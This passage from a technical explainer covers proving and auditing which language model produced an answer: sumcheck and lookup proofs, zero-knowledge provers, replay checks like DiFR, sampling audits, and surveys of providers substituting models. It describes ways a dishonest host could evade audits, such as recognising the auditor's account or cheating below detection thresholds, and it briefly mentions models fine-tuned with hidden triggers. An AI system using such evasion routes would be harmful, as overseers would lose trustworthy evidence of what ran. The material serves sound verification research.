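2. Blend the columns of *B* in the same way with *s*. This gives −1 × (5, 7) + 2 × (6, 8) = (7, 9).
3. Multiply the two results entry by entry and add: 7 × 7 + 8 × 9 = 121.
4. Blend both the rows and the columns of *C*. The rows give (91, 106), and the columns then give −91 + 2 × 106 = 121.

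The two answers match. If the prover had changed the 50 in *C* to 51, the fourth step would have given 127.

The prover must commit to *C* before it learns *r* and *s*. If it had known them, it could have changed the 50 to 51 and the 19 to 16, and the two errors would have cancelled, giving 121 again. When the numbers are chosen afterwards, a wrong *C* of this size passes with a probability of at most 2/*p*, or about one in a billion. Solberg draws the random numbers from a much larger set, which makes the risk far smaller.

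The third step is still long for a real model, where the rows have thousands of entries. The *sumcheck protocol* shortens it. In the example, the prover wants to show that 7 × 7 + 8 × 9 = 121. Draw one straight line through 7 and 8, which is 7 + *t*, and another through 7 and 9, which is 7 + 2*t*. Their product is

*g*(*t*) = (7 + *t*)(7 + 2*t*) = 49 + 21*t* + 2*t*².

The prover sends *g*. The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 49 + 72 = 121, then picks a random *t*, say 4, and computes *g*(4) = 165. To check this result, it needs only the values of the two lines at 4, which are 11 and 15, and their product is 165.

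A prover that claimed 127 would have to send a different quadratic, because the true one adds up to 121. Two different quadratics agree at most at two points, so checking at a random *t* would almost certainly expose the false claim. Each round halves the length of the sum, so a row of 5,120 entries, the width of the model Qwen2.5-32B, takes 13 rounds.

The number 11 is a blend of the entries in *A*, and 15 is a blend of the entries in *B*. If *B* holds the model's weights, the prover shows that 15 is consistent with the published commitment. If *A* came from the previous layer, the prover must next prove the claim about 11. The proof therefore works backwards through the model to the input.

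The sumcheck also saves the prover a lot of work. Multiplying an *m* × *k* matrix by a *k* × *n* matrix in the usual way takes *mkn* multiplications, while the number of steps in the sumcheck is roughly proportional to *mk* + *kn*. For 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and one of Qwen2.5-32B's largest weight matrices, *mk* + *kn* is over 3,000 times smaller than *mkn*.

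The prover doesn't need to exchange messages with the verifier either. It gets each random number by hashing everything it has committed to and sent so far, so it can't choose the number, and anyone can recompute it later.

### Lookup tables for everything else

A model also rounds numbers, takes exponentials and applies other functions that are hard to express as additions and multiplications. For these, the system publishes a table of inputs and correct outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table.

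Going through the pairs one at a time would take too long. Sable uses a method called LogUp. Write each pair as a single number *a*<sub>i</sub>, and let *m*(*v*) be the number of times the prover used table entry *v*. If every *a*<sub>i</sub> is in the table, then

Σ 1/(*Z* − *a*<sub>i</sub>) = Σ *m*(*v*)/(*Z* − *v*)

for any *Z*, and the verifier tests this at one random value. A wrong pair adds a term on the left that nothing on the right can cancel. The exception is a wrong pair used exactly *p* times, because *p* copies of anything add up to zero modulo *p*. A run of 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B needs about 108 billion lookups, many more than *p*, so Sable splits them into groups smaller than *p*.

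Tables also grow quickly with precision. A table for 16-bit inputs has 65,536 rows, but one for 32-bit inputs would have over four billion. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes one solution, which is to split long numbers into pieces of about 5 to 12 bits and look each piece up in a small table.

### Exactly what the proof shows

In Sable, the verifier starts with the input *x*, the output *y*, the rules for choosing tokens, the commitment to the weights, and a nonce that the verifier supplied. A valid proof shows that the committed weights, run on *x* under those rules, give exactly *y* and stop where *y* stops. This is the equation M(*x*; *r*) = *y* from the definition of faithful execution, with the committed weights in place of M.

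The nonce makes it harder for a dishonest host to run M twenty times and keep the one approval. The random choices depend on the nonce and the prompt, so repeated runs with the same nonce and prompt give the same answer. The host could still claim a fault and ask for a fresh nonce until it got an answer it liked. Solberg suggests that clients count how often a host claims a fault.

Several things remain outside the proof:

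- **Whether the commitment belongs to M.** If M's weights are public, anyone can recompute the commitment and compare. If they are secret, the supplier has only the provider's word for it, as with the measurement of a closed model.
- **Whether the input was genuine.** If the invoice amount is false, the proof will correctly show what M does with the false amount.
- **How the provider chose the tokens, unless the proof includes this.** A model's calculation ends in a score for every possible next token, and a separate rule picks one. A proof that covers only the scores lets the provider pick another token.
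- **Who sent the message.** Anyone can forward a proof, so the company still has to sign the approval.

The verifier also needs the right *x*. Solberg's proof covers the entire token sequence, including any standing instructions, and the verifier must see all of it. A company that wants to keep its instructions private would need a different kind of proof.

### The estimate of 18 days

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days of commitment and 18 days of proving, which makes current proofs impractical. It credits the estimate to *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025).

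*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) describes an early system for proving the computations of large language models. Ong and colleagues took two of its timings for a model with 13 billion parameters, 986 seconds and 803 seconds, and multiplied each by 2,000 tokens. They describe the 803 seconds as the time to check a proof, but Karvonen and colleagues describe it as the time to make one.

The multiplication appears to be a mistake. According to Solberg, who cites zkLLM's own results, the 803 seconds already covers 2,048 tokens, and the 986 seconds is spent only once, to commit to the model. If so, the estimate counts the tokens twice, and proving a run of about 2,000 tokens takes around 13 minutes instead of 18 days. *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, a University of Waterloo project page from zkLLM's developers, gives a similar figure of 15 minutes per inference, but no token count.

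The mistake is easy to make because a model writes its answer one token at a time, with a separate pass for each. But once the answer exists, the prover can feed the prompt and the whole answer through the model in a single pass, which produces the scores at every position.

### The cost of a 1,000-token answer

Solberg compares systems by the time they need per parameter per token. ZkLLM took 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and Sable took 0.48 to 0.75 on Qwen2.5-32B. Multiplying by the model's parameter count and by 1,000 tokens gives the times below. Two of the models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the calculation counts only the parameters used.

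| System | Model | Processor | Time per 1,000 tokens | Weights stay secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2, 13 billion parameters | NVIDIA A100 | About 393 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion | NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 | About 16 to 24 seconds | No |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 3.3 billion used per token | NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 | About 11 to 21 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 16.2 billion used per token | NVIDIA H100 | About 9 seconds | Yes |

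If zkLLM's time grew in proportion to the model's size, it would take about 980 seconds for Qwen2.5-32B, or 40 to 64 times as long as Sable. Part of that gap comes from hardware, because Sable's processor has 3.5 times as many cores as the A100 and a higher clock speed. zkLLM also does extra work to hide the weights, which Sable doesn't hide.

The times in the table cover all tokens processed, including those in the prompt. Sable would take around 90 seconds for a 1,000-token answer to a 3,000-token prompt. The shortest whole-model run that Solberg reports was 4,096 tokens and took 92.5 seconds. A run of only 1,000 tokens would probably take longer than the table implies, because some of the work is the same at any length.

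These figures for FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, come from Solberg's account of it. FlashProve proves 24 sequences of 1,024 tokens together in 223 seconds. That averages about 9 seconds per sequence, but a single customer couldn't get a proof that quickly. By default, each proof checks only one token, the one the model should choose next after reading the sequence. An optional setting checks every token of an answer, but by a looser standard.

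*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) instead proves each layer of the model separately. Hashes link the proofs to ensure that each layer's output is the next layer's input. Several machines can work on the proofs at the same time. The weights stay secret, and the proofs for a 12-layer model total only about 83 kilobytes. But the largest complete layer that Wang measured had a width of 128, compared with 768 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 5,120 for Qwen2.5-32B. Wang projects that the proofs for that GPT-2 model would take about 14 minutes if the layers were done one after another, or about 2 minutes on 12 GPUs. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so these projections are weak evidence of how long the proofs would take for a current model.

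### Is this cheap enough?

Proving the computation is probably worthwhile for the invoice. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, based on public GPU rental prices. The agent calls M twice per invoice, so proofs of that length would cost about 13 cents for an approval worth 4,800 dollars. The supplier could ship the parts while the provider was still making the proof.

The objection is much stronger for a provider that answers millions of requests. Making a proof for Qwen2.5-32B takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with Solberg's own software, and about 90 times as long as with a faster standard set-up. Proving every answer would therefore take dozens of times as much computing power as answering alone. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) call the overhead of full proofs prohibitive and propose checking random parts of a run instead.

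One natural response is to prove only the answers that matter. Wang intends the proofs for medical, legal and regulatory decisions and for audits after the fact, not for live conversation. An auditor could also ask for proofs of a sample of last month's approvals. This works if the provider had to publish its commitment and fix its random choices in advance, and if it faces consequences for failing to supply a proof.

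The recipient also needs resources to receive and check the proof. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 megabytes and takes about 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Solberg describes it as a proof for auditors and plans to shrink it with a second, smaller proof that the first is valid, but this part is unfinished. FlashProve's proofs are about 19 megabytes per request.

### Which version of the model gets proved

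Models normally calculate with floating-point numbers, which computers round after each step. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, and the order depends on the hardware and on how busy the server is. A proof needs one exact answer, so most systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers.

In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B gave the highest probability to the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. A common 8-bit version did so at 95.5%. Converting the model to whole numbers had a smaller effect on tests of ability. The score fell from 83.2% to 81.8% on MMLU, which covers many school and professional subjects, and from 88.6% to 88.0% on GSM8K, a set of maths problems.

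The lookup tables don't seem to cause the gap in prediction quality. The gap didn't shrink when Solberg computed the attention step's exponentials and divisions in floating point instead, and Wang found that 16-bit tables had no measurable effect on the predictions of several small models. Using 12 bits instead of 8 for some of the numbers that enter the attention step did remove 37% of the gap, but Solberg estimates that the extra bits would make proofs 30 to 68% slower.

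This matters to the auditor because a proof about the whole-number version isn't a proof about M as the auditor tested it. One solution is for the provider to serve the whole-number version to everyone and for the auditor to test that version. Solberg wrote software that serves it as fast as the 8-bit version for a single user and at 79% of the 8-bit version's speed for 32 users at once, not counting the time to read the prompts.

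Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, would leave the served model alone and change the proof. Song, an independent researcher whose system is separate from Anthropic's FlashProve, objects that a provider that serves one version and proves another will sometimes get two different answers. An honest provider then can't produce a proof. FlashProve-Next avoids this as follows:

1. The provider commits to the weights it really uses, in their own number format, and to its hidden instructions.
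2. While the model answers, the software records intermediate results without changing them.
3. Afterwards, hashing selects a random sample of the calculation's blocks and of the steps at which the model chose a token.
4. The provider proves that each sampled block is within the error that normal rounding could cause, and that each sampled token follows the rule.

In tests on five models, the check rejected none of about 1.8 million honest blocks. The proof also hides the weights and the instructions, which would suit a company that doesn't want suppliers to see its prompt.

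But the guarantee is weaker. Song writes that with the default settings, a provider could still pass after skipping just under half of the computation or replacing just under half of the tokens. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

Song chose these settings to catch providers that save money by using a cheaper model, which would spoil nearly every block. They are a poor fit for the invoice, because changing 480 to 4,800 alters perhaps one or two tokens of the answer, and Song says the system isn't guaranteed to catch such small changes. An auditor checking for a cheaper model could accept this limit, but a supplier worried about one figure would want a proof that covers every token.

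Proving the computation is also still slow. For Qwen3-0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth the size of Qwen2.5-32B, a proof for 152 tokens took 3,878 seconds on a consumer graphics card, about 1,000 times as long as generating the answer. A later version with about half as many samples took 570 seconds on a larger card. Song also ran it on a model with 4 billion parameters, but with only six samples.

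### Secret weights

Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights. Solberg calculates that a recipient who collected about 19,000 proofs could work out all the weights. One GPU could produce that many in about three weeks. Solberg therefore recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public.

For those models, however, the auditor can download the weights, run the whole-number version and check whether the answer matches exactly, for around one-fiftieth of the cost of a proof. A proof is better if the auditor has no suitable GPU, or if many recipients want to check the same answer and only one party should have to do the expensive work.

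A proof adds the most for closed models, because outsiders can't repeat the run. Provers for these models need to be *zero-knowledge*, meaning that the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. ZkLLM, NanoZK, FlashProve and FlashProve-Next are all designed to be zero-knowledge. A provider can use FlashProve's commitment to the weights for at most 688,127 batches of proofs before having to replace it, while Song's design has no such limit.

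### Proving the agent's program

*Binding Agent ID*, by Lin and colleagues, describes a way to prove that the agent's own code ran correctly, which none of the systems above does. The agent's program runs in a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, software that can execute ordinary programs and prove that it followed each instruction.

Zhou cites a time of about 120 seconds per interaction for this system. The proof doesn't cover the model itself, so this figure isn't comparable with the times for Sable or zkLLM.

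A company could combine the two kinds of proof. One would show that the approved program sent *x* to the provider and built the approval from *y*, and the other would show that the committed weights turn *x* into *y*. The supplier could check each proof separately and confirm that *x* and *y* are the same in both. For a prompt and answer of 4,096 tokens, the published figures suggest that generating the proofs one after the other would take three to four minutes. Nobody seems to have built this combination yet.

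Even then, the tools would remain outside the proof. Song's proof can commit the provider to the text that a tool returned, so the provider can't later claim the model read something else, but Song explicitly excludes whether that text was true. The supplier can compare the invoice in *x* with its own copy. The company's purchase order is harder to check, because the supplier has never seen the company's database, and the proof would be just as valid if the order were invented.

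## The case for re-running a sample and comparing

An auditor who can get a copy of M can check an approval by running M on the same invoice and seeing whether it gives the same answer. This *replay check* takes less computation than a mathematical proof, and no more than producing the original answer did. It also doesn't need protected hardware. The auditor can check just a small sample of approvals, because that will usually expose a company that uses a cheaper model for most of its invoices.

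The main difficulty is that M may answer differently the second time even if the company was honest.

### What the record must contain

M's answer depends on everything the host sent, so the host has to keep all of it. For the invoice, a replay check would work like this:

1. For each call to M, the host records the standing instructions, the clerk's request, the list of tools, the text that the tools returned, the exact version of M, its settings and the random seed. The *seed* is the number from which the software generates its random choices.
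2. The host signs a hash of this record along with the approval.
3. Later, the auditor asks for the record and compares it with the signed hash.
4. The auditor runs M on the recorded input with the same settings and seed.
5. The auditor compares the two answers.

The auditor uses the recorded tool results instead of calling the tools again, because the company's database may have changed since.

The host could still have put a false input in the record. In Zhou's log, the sender also signs the input, which proves what the supplier's invoice contained. Nobody outside the company signs the standing instructions, so the auditor has to read them to check that they don't determine M's answer in advance. The seed could come from a nonce that the supplier sends with the invoice, as in Solberg's system, so that the host can't keep trying seeds until M approves.

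### Why an honest second run can differ

The cause, again, is that rounded sums depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

Karvonen and colleagues explain why this order varies. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the GPU splits up its additions. The GPU type and software version also affect the order. In a mixture-of-experts model, the other requests in the batch can affect which parts of the model process a given word.

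The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two have nearly the same score. One run picks "approve" and the other picks "accept", and each then continues from its own text. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which sent the same prompt to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times. The model gave 80 different answers, even though it always took the highest-scoring token.

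### How DiFR scores each token

With DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", the auditor avoids this problem by feeding the prompt and the provider's whole answer through M in a single pass instead of generating a second answer. At each position, the auditor works out which token M would have chosen after the provider's text so far, so one changed token doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. A single pass also handles three to five times as many tokens per second as generating an answer does, so the check takes less compute than the original run.

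The auditor also has to reproduce the random choices. Most current software makes them with the Gumbel-Max method. It uses the seed to draw a random number *g*<sub>i</sub> for each possible token, and adds it to the model's score ℓ<sub>i</sub> for that token:

*z*<sub>i</sub> = ℓ<sub>i</sub> + *T* × *g*<sub>i</sub>

Here *T* is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice is. The sampler picks the token with the highest total. If the auditor would have chosen token *a* but the provider's answer contains token *b*, DiFR's score for that position is *z*<sub>a</sub> − *z*<sub>b</sub>.

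Suppose the auditor's totals are 5.1 for "approve", 5.0 for "reject" and 1.3 for "refund". If the provider's answer is "approve", the gap is 0. If it is "reject", the gap is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it is "refund", the gap is 3.8, which is much more suspicious. DiFR averages the gaps over many tokens, capping very large ones so that no single gap can dominate the average.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models, with 2,000 prompts for each. The provider and the auditor chose the same token more than 98% of the time. The table shows roughly how many tokens the auditor needed to detect a change almost perfectly with a false alarm rate of at most 1%.

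| What the provider changed | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B, with several GPU set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Used a different seed | 100 to 500 | 300 |
| Stored the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 | 100 to 500 | 1,000 |
| Stored the model's working memory in 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 | A few thousand at most | Not detected with 10,000 |

When the auditor used the same GPU type and software as the provider, DiFR detected all of these changes in all three models within a few thousand tokens.

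An invoice approval might contain 50 tokens, so the auditor would have to combine many approvals. The result then applies to the whole batch, and it would be easy to miss one false figure in it. The auditor could look for single large gaps instead, but this works much better on matching hardware. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, only about one honest gap in 10,000 was above 0.91 when both sides used the same type of GPU. With a different type, one in 1,000 was above 4. (These figures leave out the rare tokens that the auditor's settings would have excluded altogether.)

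The provider has to accept a seed and disclose how it uses that seed. Otherwise, the auditor can still measure the probability M assigns to the provider's text, but this test usually needs five to ten times as many tokens to detect a model with compressed weights. A provider can also defeat it by adjusting the temperature until the average probability looks right.

A variant called Activation-DiFR compares some of the model's internal values, which the provider sends in compressed form. It can detect 4-bit weights from just two tokens. But it shows only that M processed the text, not that M generated it. The ten-line script could fill in its template, run the result through M once and get the correct internal values.

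Karvonen and colleagues also checked five public services that offer Llama 3.1 8B. Two had scores consistent with the versions they advertised, and the other three differed more from the reference. Two of those three seemed to be using an older prompt format with a different system message, which probably explains much of the gap. A high score therefore shows that something differs from the auditor's set-up, but the auditor still has to find out whether the cause is a cheaper model or a harmless difference in formatting.

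### Making the answers exactly repeatable

These statistics would be unnecessary if M gave the same answer every time. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Thinking Machines Lab showed that much of the variation disappears if the GPU's software always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. The results are then identical as long as the model, the software and the type of GPU stay the same.

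EigenAI, the service that signs its answers, takes this approach. Zhou reports that it achieved bit-for-bit identical results on fixed types of GPU with a negligible loss of speed. A recipient with the same type of GPU can therefore test the signed claim about the model. A re-run would also reveal whether part of the prompt had been passed off as output, since M would almost certainly not produce the missing words from the shortened prompt. The signature would need to cover the seed and settings too, or the provider could choose them afterwards to fit the answer.

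Exact repetition suits the supplier far better than a statistical score, because if an honest run always matches, a single mismatch is enough to reject the approval, even if only one digit differs. But the auditor needs the same type of GPU and the same software, so providers that use several types of GPU would have to record which type produced each answer.

### Comparing only the finished text

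An auditor without access to the model's internal scores can still compare the two answers as text. Zhou's main measure, CharMatch, counts the positions at which both answers have the same character and divides the total by the length of the longer answer.

Zhou's study of nine models from seven providers made 15,120 such comparisons. The average match between repeated answers from the same model varied widely.

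| Model | Average match with itself |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.701 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
| Grok 4 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

There are two reasons to be somewhat cautious about these figures. Zhou describes 100 prompts with ten repetitions for each model, which would make 9,000 calls in total, but reports only 5,400. The calls also went through OpenRouter, a relay that can spread requests for an open model across several hosts, so some of the low scores may reflect differences between hosts.

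CharMatch is also fragile. "The invoice matches." and "This invoice matches." mean the same thing, but the extra letter shifts everything after it, so only 2 of 21 positions agree and the score is 0.095. But two 100-character approvals that differ in one digit score 0.99. That would pass Zhou's threshold of 0.98 for agents that write code, even if the changed digit turned 4,800 into 9,800. For a structured message like an approval, the auditor should compare the fields exactly.

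For prose, Zhou lowers the threshold to 0.10 to allow for rewording. The average match between different providers' models is 0.114, which is above this threshold, although Zhou says it is well below. We can't tell from the average how many pairs pass, since a few near-identical answers could have raised it. But a threshold below the average match for the wrong model is hard to justify, and Zhou's own analysis of all nine models puts the best threshold at 0.146.

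Even a threshold of 0.146 doesn't separate the models well. Zhou measures the separation with Youden's *J*, which here is the share of same-model pairs that pass minus the share of different-model pairs that pass. A perfect test would score 1, and this one scores 0.572. Zhou estimates elsewhere that at most about 2% of different-model pairs pass. If 2% is right for this threshold, 59% of same-model pairs pass, so an honest agent would fail about four checks in ten.

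Zhou proposes using four measures together, including word overlap, and flagging an answer if any of them falls below its own threshold. This would catch more substitutes, but it would also give an honest answer four chances to fail. Word overlap, the best single measure, has a *J* of only 0.592, and Zhou's table of thresholds doesn't give a value for the combination, so the case for the combined test remains unproven. An auditor would do better to set the threshold for one model and one task, and to avoid text comparison for models that rarely repeat themselves.

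The measure did well in an easier test. Zhou fine-tuned three small open models to misbehave in response to certain triggers, and replay checks on ordinary prompts detected about 99% of these altered models. The fine-tuning had changed their ordinary answers so much that the average match with the original was only 0.057. Zhou acknowledges that a more careful attacker might change those answers less.

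### What 50 passed checks show

Suppose an agent passes every replay check in an audit. How often could it still be giving answers that would fail? Let *p* be the share of prompts on which its answer would fail the comparison. If the auditor picks *n* prompts at random, the chance that all of them pass is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The auditor wants to rule out any *p* that would make this result very unlikely, say with a probability below α. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> equal to α and solving for *p* gives Zhou's bound:

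*p* ≤ 1 − α<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

For 99% confidence, α is 0.01. With 50 passed checks, the bound is 1 − 0.01<sup>1/50</sup>, or about 8.8% (Zhou gives 8.9%). With 200 checks it falls to 2.3%, and with 500 to 0.9%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 4,600 checks.

The bound limits how many answers could fail, but not which ones. An agent that cheats only on invoices above 50,000 dollars, where wrong answers do the most damage, could stay within the 8.8% bound.

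It also requires every check to pass, which is difficult even for an honest agent when its runs vary. An honest agent that passes each check 99% of the time has only a 61% chance of passing 50 in a row. At the 59% pass rate from the text comparison, it would have practically no chance. The auditor could allow a few failures, but that would weaken the bound.

Most importantly, the audit prompts must resemble the agent's real work, and the agent must not be able to recognise them. An audit that uses 50 tidy sample invoices provides little evidence about how the agent handles blurry scans in German. A dishonest host that spots the auditor's account can pass any number of checks by running M for the auditor and a cheaper model for everyone else.

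### Committing first and sampling afterwards

The auditor can avoid both problems by checking real messages that the company has already answered. At the end of each day, the company publishes a commitment to its full log of inputs and answers. The auditor chooses entries at random only after that, then asks for the records. By then the company can't improve its answers, and the sample comes from its real work. The company could leave some approvals out of the log, but each supplier has a signed approval and can check that the log includes it.

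Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, apply the same idea inside a single run of the model. Their method checks a few of the model's neurons, the small units that each combine several numbers into one:

1. Before any request, someone publishes a commitment to M's weights.
2. The provider answers the request and commits to the value of every neuron in that run.
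3. The verifier sends a random number, which selects one neuron in the final layer.
4. The provider reveals that neuron's value, the values that feed into it and the weights between them. The verifier repeats this small calculation.
5. The random number then selects one of the neurons that fed into the first, and the two sides continue in this way back to the input.

The commitments are *Merkle trees*. The provider hashes its values, hashes those hashes in groups, and repeats this until a single hash remains, which it publishes. It can later reveal any value along with a short list of hashes that links the value to the published hash.

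Checking neurons scattered around the model would be simpler, but the researchers found that differences between two models tend to show up only in the later layers. A path from output to input always includes those layers and ends at an input the verifier already knows.

This takes the provider milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full proof. In tests on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, the checks consistently distinguished the committed model from a substitute, and attempts to forge the neuron values failed.

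But the guarantee is weaker against a provider that tampers with the run. If the provider changes one neuron in a layer of *N*, a single random path has only a 1/*N* chance of including that neuron. For a layer of 5,120 neurons, that is about 0.02%, and the verifier would need roughly 3,500 paths for an even chance of detecting the change. One of the forgery tests made a drastic change, swapping the most likely token with the least likely one. Someone altering an invoice would probably swap two plausible figures, which could be harder to detect. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary cheating by a language model's provider as an open problem.

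The paper also describes a version with two competing providers, at least one of which must be honest. If the two disagree, they compare their runs at a few points to locate the dispute, and the verifier settles it. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the model's size. For the invoice, it may be hard to find a second provider that is allowed to run M.

### Who can re-run a closed model

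Anyone with suitable hardware can re-run an open model. If M is closed, the auditor can usually reach it only through the provider's web interface. This is enough to check the host, because if the ten-line script wrote the approval, the provider's answer will probably differ from it.

But re-running a sample is a poor check on the provider. If the provider has replaced M with a cheaper model for everyone, the original answer and the auditor's new one may well match because both come from the cheaper model. If the provider has legitimately updated M since the approval, an honest host may fail the comparison. The host or the auditor would need a contract that keeps the old version available. Zhou also proposes a small proof that hides the two texts and shows only that they are similar enough, but someone still has to vouch for where the second text came from.

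The provider could give its weights to an independent auditor under a confidentiality agreement. Failing that, it has to do the re-run itself and prove the result. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, describe such a system:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to a high-precision version of M.
2. The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's.
3. With every answer, the provider sends a commitment to the model's scores at each step.
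4. After receiving an answer, the auditor reveals who they are and demands a proof for it.
5. The provider runs the high-precision version on the same text and proves how far its scores are from the committed ones.

Using a smaller or lower-precision model changes the scores far more than rounding does. The researchers turned the scores into probabilities and measured how far apart the two versions were at each step, on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance was above 0.1 at 0.017% of steps for an honest run of LLaMA3-70B, 1.7% with 8-bit arithmetic, and 11% with the much smaller LLaMA3-8B.

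Guo and colleagues set their thresholds to give about one false alarm in 100,000 requests. They had only a few thousand honest requests to test, so they extrapolated this rate from a statistical model. At these thresholds, they detected 42 to 99% of answers from a smaller model, but only 1.3 to 10.3% of answers from a model using 8-bit arithmetic.

A low detection rate can still be useful if the auditor checks enough answers. If a provider cheats on a share *c* of requests and the test detects a share *d* of those, the number of audits needed to keep the chance of escape down to η is

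*n* = log η / log(1 − *c* × *d*).

If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and an audit has a 1% chance of detecting a cheated request, catching the provider with 95% probability takes about 3,000 audits. If the chance of detection is 42%, about 70 audits are enough. The number of audits needed doesn't depend on how many customers the provider has, so auditing is a small burden for a large provider.

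In the prototype, recording the scores slowed the provider by at most about 1%. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long to produce as the answer, but the provider has to make very few of them. The design doesn't need protected GPUs, but the prototype's proofs come from software in an Intel TDX machine, so they rely on the same attestation keys that researchers have extracted, unless the provider switches to much slower mathematical proofs.

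The researchers assume that the provider can't recognise the auditor and that it cheats on at least 10% of requests. The 10% assumption is reasonable for a provider that wants to cut its computing costs, since it would gain little from cheating on a handful of answers, but not for someone who wants to falsify one particular approval.

### Which cheating a sample deters

Suppose an auditor checks 1% of a company's messages, chosen at random after the company has committed to all of them, and the test is perfect. If 200 messages are false, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

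1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup> ≈ 87%.

If only one message is false, the chance of catching it is 1%. With a test that detects 42% of the false messages it checks, the chance of catching at least one of the 200 falls to about 57%.

Whether re-running a sample deters cheating depends on the penalty. If a company has a 1% chance of being caught for each false answer, it loses money on average when the penalty is more than 100 times what it gains from that answer. For example, if a cheaper model saves the company one cent per answer, a fine of just over a dollar for each false answer found is enough. Sampling is therefore a good way to deter routine model substitution, especially when the company expects to stay in business and has a contract to lose.

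Suppose a dishonest employee changes one approval from 4,800 to 48,000 dollars and shares the extra 43,200 with the supplier. To deter this, the penalty would have to exceed 4.3 million dollars, and the employee may have left before anyone checks. An attacker who has broken into the host won't care about penalties on the company. Even if the audit finds the false approval, the money will probably be gone.

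The company could re-run M on every payment approval above, say, 10,000 dollars and hold the payment until the answers match. The re-run should be on a machine that the first host doesn't control. It would cost about as much as the original approval and take a few seconds, so there is little reason to check only a random sample of these approvals.

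## How often the declared model is not the one that answered

The disagreement over whether accountability is enough or proof is needed depends partly on how often companies and providers misstate the model. If they rarely do, the auditor can accept the name "M" in a signed approval and leave the occasional lie to contracts and penalties. The auditor needs other evidence if misstatements are common.

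The best measurements come from the services that sell access to models, where most agents get their answers. These measurements don't cover the signed messages that agents send afterwards.

### Companies that host open models

A customer who rents a Llama model from a hosting company sees only text. But Meta publishes the weights, so the customer can run the genuine model and compare. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test:

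1. Choose about 25 prompts, and ask both the service and the genuine model to continue each one about ten times.
2. Take two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token.
3. Average this count over pairs of genuine answers, pairs of the service's answers, and mixed pairs with one of each.
4. Compute *D* = genuine average + service average − 2 × mixed average.

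If one model wrote everything, mixed pairs match as well as the others, and *D* is close to zero. Suppose the answers match at 12 positions on average within each set, but at 9 in mixed pairs. Then *D* = 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To see whether chance could explain this, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recomputes *D*. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a *D* of 6 or more, the service fails the test.

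The test needs no seed and no help from the service. In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied it to 31 *endpoints*, each one model sold by one company, covering four Llama models and nine companies. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

At a 5% false alarm rate, 31 endpoints that all matched Meta's weights would produce one or two failures, so most of the 11 differences are probably real. They aren't necessarily fraud, because a company may have compressed the weights, added a watermark or implemented a setting wrongly. The test can't tell these causes apart, but it can measure the size of a difference, and some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than an entirely different model would have been.

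### Resellers of closed models

Only the maker of a closed model has its weights, so the best available reference is the maker's own service. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used this reference to test what they call shadow APIs. These are resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 in regions where the maker doesn't sell them, and don't document where their answers come from. The researchers found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. In late 2025, they tested eight models on each of three popular services, for a total of 24 endpoints.

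The main tool was LLMmap, which sends a model a set of carefully chosen questions and compares its answers with those of known models in a database to find the closest match. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%), the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. At three more, the closest match was the advertised model, but the answers were unusually far from the official ones.

The 11 mismatches are a mixed group:

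| Advertised model | Closest match | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open model | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B, a small open model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, the version without extended reasoning | 2 |
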